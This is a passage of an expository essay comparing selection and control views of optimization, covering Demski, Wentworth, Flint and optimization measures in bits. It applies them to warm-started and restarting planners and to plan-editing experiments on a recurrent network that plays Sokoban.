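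Unlike a car at speed, some systems can keep planning without changing their situation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a neural network that plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. A bad push can make a level unsolvable, but walking around is harmless apart from a small penalty. The network sometimes walks in a circle before it pushes a box, and its internal plan changes 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times. Each circle returns the game to the same position, so the plan can improve without any options being lost.

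### Two kinds of object or two kinds of analysis?

At the end of the essay, Demski suggests that selection and control may be kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. We can study any optimizer from the inside, by asking how well it chooses among options, or from the outside, by asking how well its output works in the real environment, and both approaches are useful for a chess program.

Both questions are also necessary for the planners here, because their answers can disagree even with a perfect model. In the example with κ = 0.2, each update of the restarting planner closes 20 percent of the gap between zero and the best action. The planner succeeds at selection because every update improves on its starting point, but it fails at control because the deviation keeps growing. An engineer who looked only at the cost before and after each update would not detect this failure.

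Demski likens the distinction to the one between a map and the territory it represents, since a search inside a controller can only be as good as its model. John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) makes this the main distinction. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can compare the rocks directly on a balance, or weigh them all, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The algorithm can be the same in both cases, but the first search runs on the rocks and the second on a model of them. Wentworth argues that alternatives exist only in a model, because the world takes one course.

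By this account, every rollout is search in a map, whether or not the planner keeps its plan. The machine's feedback loop operates in the territory. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter notes that most optimization alternates between map and territory. A receding-horizon planner does so at every control step. The distinction helps locate errors, but it doesn't separate the restarting planner from the warm-started one.

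Wentworth describes a map as an investment that helps with many tasks, as a street map helps with any journey. A vehicle model can also be reused across tasks, but the carried plan is a partial answer to one problem and may be a poor starting point if the task changes.

A reviewer of Demski's essay prefers to distinguish internal search from external optimization, which is behavior that reliably brings about some result. The reviewer treats internal search as a special case of external optimization. A reply to the review points out that a search with a bad model may optimize nothing in the outside world. The restarting planner at κ = 0.2 gives another reason to distinguish the two, since it has a perfect model and still doesn't bring the machine to its target.

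### Treating the machine and the plan as one system

For the external side, the reviewer relies on Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), which defines an optimizing system without requiring a separate optimizer. Such a system is a physical process that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, as does a team of people building a house. A satellite doesn't, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

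This definition suits a warm-started planner, whose behavior depends on both the machine's state and the plan. In the linear examples of Ito and colleagues, the state and the plan should both settle at zero. The pair is an optimizing system in Flint's sense if its growth factors are below 1, because it then returns to zero after a disturbance to either part. At κ = 0.2, the machine is part of an optimizing system with the planner that repeats its last action, but not with the restarting planner. Both planners search equally well at each step, so the search alone can't explain the difference.

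Flint also asks how clearly a system divides into an optimizer and what it optimizes. A robot that moves a vase divides easily. It can still work if someone shifts the vase, but a small change to its code may disable it. In a warm-started planner, the plan is more like the vase than the code. If someone changes a few of the plan's numbers, later updates usually correct them, whereas reversing the sign of the cost makes the planner steer toward the worst outcomes it can find.

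Another of Flint's measures is retargetability, or how easily a small change gives the system a new target. Changing the cost function retargets both planners, but the restarting planner responds fully at the next step. The warm-started planner first has to move its plan away from the old target, and it may never reach the new one if several local minima lie in between.

We can use Flint's account to determine that the machine and the planner together reach a target, but not whether the planner compared options along the way. An exact formula for the best action would produce the same kind of system without a search.

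### Choosing a baseline

Both views need some way to measure how much optimization a planner has done. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky that starts from a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer:

optimization in bits = −log₂(default probability of an outcome at least this good)

If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, reaching the second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

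For a warm-started planner, the score depends heavily on which distribution we use as the default. Take predictive sampling with 1,000 candidates per step again, for a single action whose cost keeps falling as the action increases. Each step moves the plan by about 3.2 standard deviations:

| Step | Distance of plan from base, in standard deviations | Score against the current proposal | Score against the base |
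|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| 2 | 6.5 | 11 bits | 34 bits |
| 3 | 9.7 | 11 bits | 73 bits |

The score against the current proposal never changes, because the best of 1,000 draws is always near the top thousandth of the distribution it came from. This score therefore mostly measures the size of the batch. A planner that restarts at every step would score the same, even though it never gets beyond about 3.2 standard deviations. The three scores add up to 32 bits, less than half of the 73 bits that the plan has gained over the base.

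The score against the base includes the earlier steps, but it differs from the KL divergence used above to measure drift. The divergence counts every change, so if a plan wanders randomly in a direction that doesn't affect the cost, its divergence from the base grows but its score doesn't.

Once the car is moving, comparing its behavior with the base requires a counterfactual. We could ask what zero commands plus noise would do from the car's current position, but this leaves out what earlier plans did to get the car there. If we instead imagine that the planner had never controlled the car, it might still be at the starting line, and almost any lap would look highly optimized by comparison.

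With an unstable machine, the second baseline gives a score that grows without limit. If deviations grow by 20 percent per step without control, the probability that random commands leave the machine within a narrow band around its target eventually falls by a factor of 1.2 with each step. A controller that keeps the machine in the band therefore gains another 0.26 bits per step, although its performance hasn't improved. For a pendulum whose tilt grows by 8 percent per step, at 50 steps per second, the gain is about 5.6 bits per second in the linear model. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes the term "optimization power" for such a rate, by analogy with energy per unit time. The rate is a sensible measure of the work needed to keep a machine balanced, but the total depends mainly on how long the controller has been on.

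In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter argues that choosing the default distribution is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same result represents different amounts of optimization, and we can't measure the difference without already knowing how hard each task is. A planner's base distribution is a definite default, but its covariance is often only a search setting, so the score in bits, like the drift in nats, depends on that setting.

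Yudkowsky's score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The post considers an alternative by Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities, much as MPPI converts costs into weights. Rescaling the utilities then changes the number of bits. In MPPI, the temperature λ would set this scale, so lowering the cost by 10 would count as 10 nats at λ = 1 but only 5 at λ = 2. A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), presents evidence against the hope that a measure could do for optimization what Shannon's does for information.

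### Erasing the plan

Whether the planner is selecting or controlling is harder to settle than how much the carried plan contributes to what the machine does next. An engineer can measure that contribution by making two copies of the machine and planner partway through a simulated run, replacing the plan in one copy with the planner's starting plan, and comparing how the two behave under the same random draws and disturbances. A third copy, with its plan intact but different random draws, shows how much the behavior would vary anyway.

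Two ideas support this test. Flint points out that when a program finds the square root of two by gradient descent, someone can overwrite its current estimate during the run without changing the final answer. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests locating an optimizer by changing part of a system and running the system again. If it then stops reaching good states, that part probably belongs to the optimizer.

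A restarting planner passes the test trivially, because it has no plan to erase. For a warm-started planner, the linear example gives exact predictions. The difference between the two copies follows the same equations as the machine and the plan themselves, so it shrinks or grows at the same rate as any other disturbance. These are the results for the machine whose deviations grow by 20 percent per step, with a planner that repeats its last action:

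| Update weight κ | Effect of erasing the plan once | Effect of erasing it at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | grows by 4% per step | machine diverges faster |
| 0.2 | halves about every 34 steps | machine becomes unstable |
| 0.5 | halves about every 3 steps | machine stays stable |
| 1 | none | none |

At κ = 0.2, the machine recovers if its plan is erased once but diverges if the plan is erased at every step, so it needs the memory. At κ = 1, the planner still stores a plan, but each update overwrites it completely, so the planner is warm-started only in its code.

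When the cost has several minima, one erasure can permanently change the outcome. In Flint's example, the program minimizes (x² − 2)², which has minima at √2 and −√2. Overwriting the estimate with −1 sends the program to −√2, and overwriting it with 0 stops the program immediately because the slope there is zero.

A car approaching a tree is a similar case. Suppose it can pass on either side at the same cost, and its current plan goes to the right. If we erase the plan while the car is still far away, predictive sampling finds candidates on both sides and chooses the left about half the time. If we erase it after the car has moved well to the right, the left route is longer or impossible, so the planner chooses the right again. Erasing the plan at different distances therefore shows when the car's position, rather than the stored plan, starts to determine the side. The test doesn't remove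 all the influence of earlier searches, because erasing the plan doesn't undo the movement they have already caused.

The erased copy can also serve as a baseline. In the predictive-sampling example, the fourth step would take the intact plan to about 13 standard deviations from the base and the erased plan to 3.2. The first three steps contribute the difference of 9.7. Both copies start from the same state, so the comparison doesn't require us to imagine a different past.

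The choice of replacement plan matters. For a quadrotor, hovering is a fairer replacement than zero thrust, because zero thrust adds a harmful command as well as removing the memory. The same draft contains a similar warning that altering empty space so that an asteroid destroys an optimizer doesn't show that the empty space was part of the optimizer.

Experiments on the Sokoban network come close to such a test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a linear model to read the network's planned box movements from its hidden state, which the network carries from one move to the next. The model predicted movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy. The researchers then edited the hidden state to represent a different direction for a box. On average, the box moved in the new direction in 49 percent of cases. The figure rose to 82 percent when they tried all three alternative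 directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end.

When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. When two plans were equally good, they could hold the network to either. A warm-started planner behaves similarly, in that its starting plan usually has a temporary effect but can have a lasting one when the options are equally good. But each edit changed only one square of the plan and left the old plan in the rest of the hidden state, which may explain why many edits failed.

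The network also shows why an erasure test can't identify selection. The same researchers found no sign that it generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the best, although they have low confidence in this negative result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same kind of network, reports that it extends its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path fails, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, which lets another path emerge. Overwriting the plan would disturb this network much as it disturbs MPPI, even though MPPI scores a thousand explicit candidates at every step and the network may never compare two complete plans.
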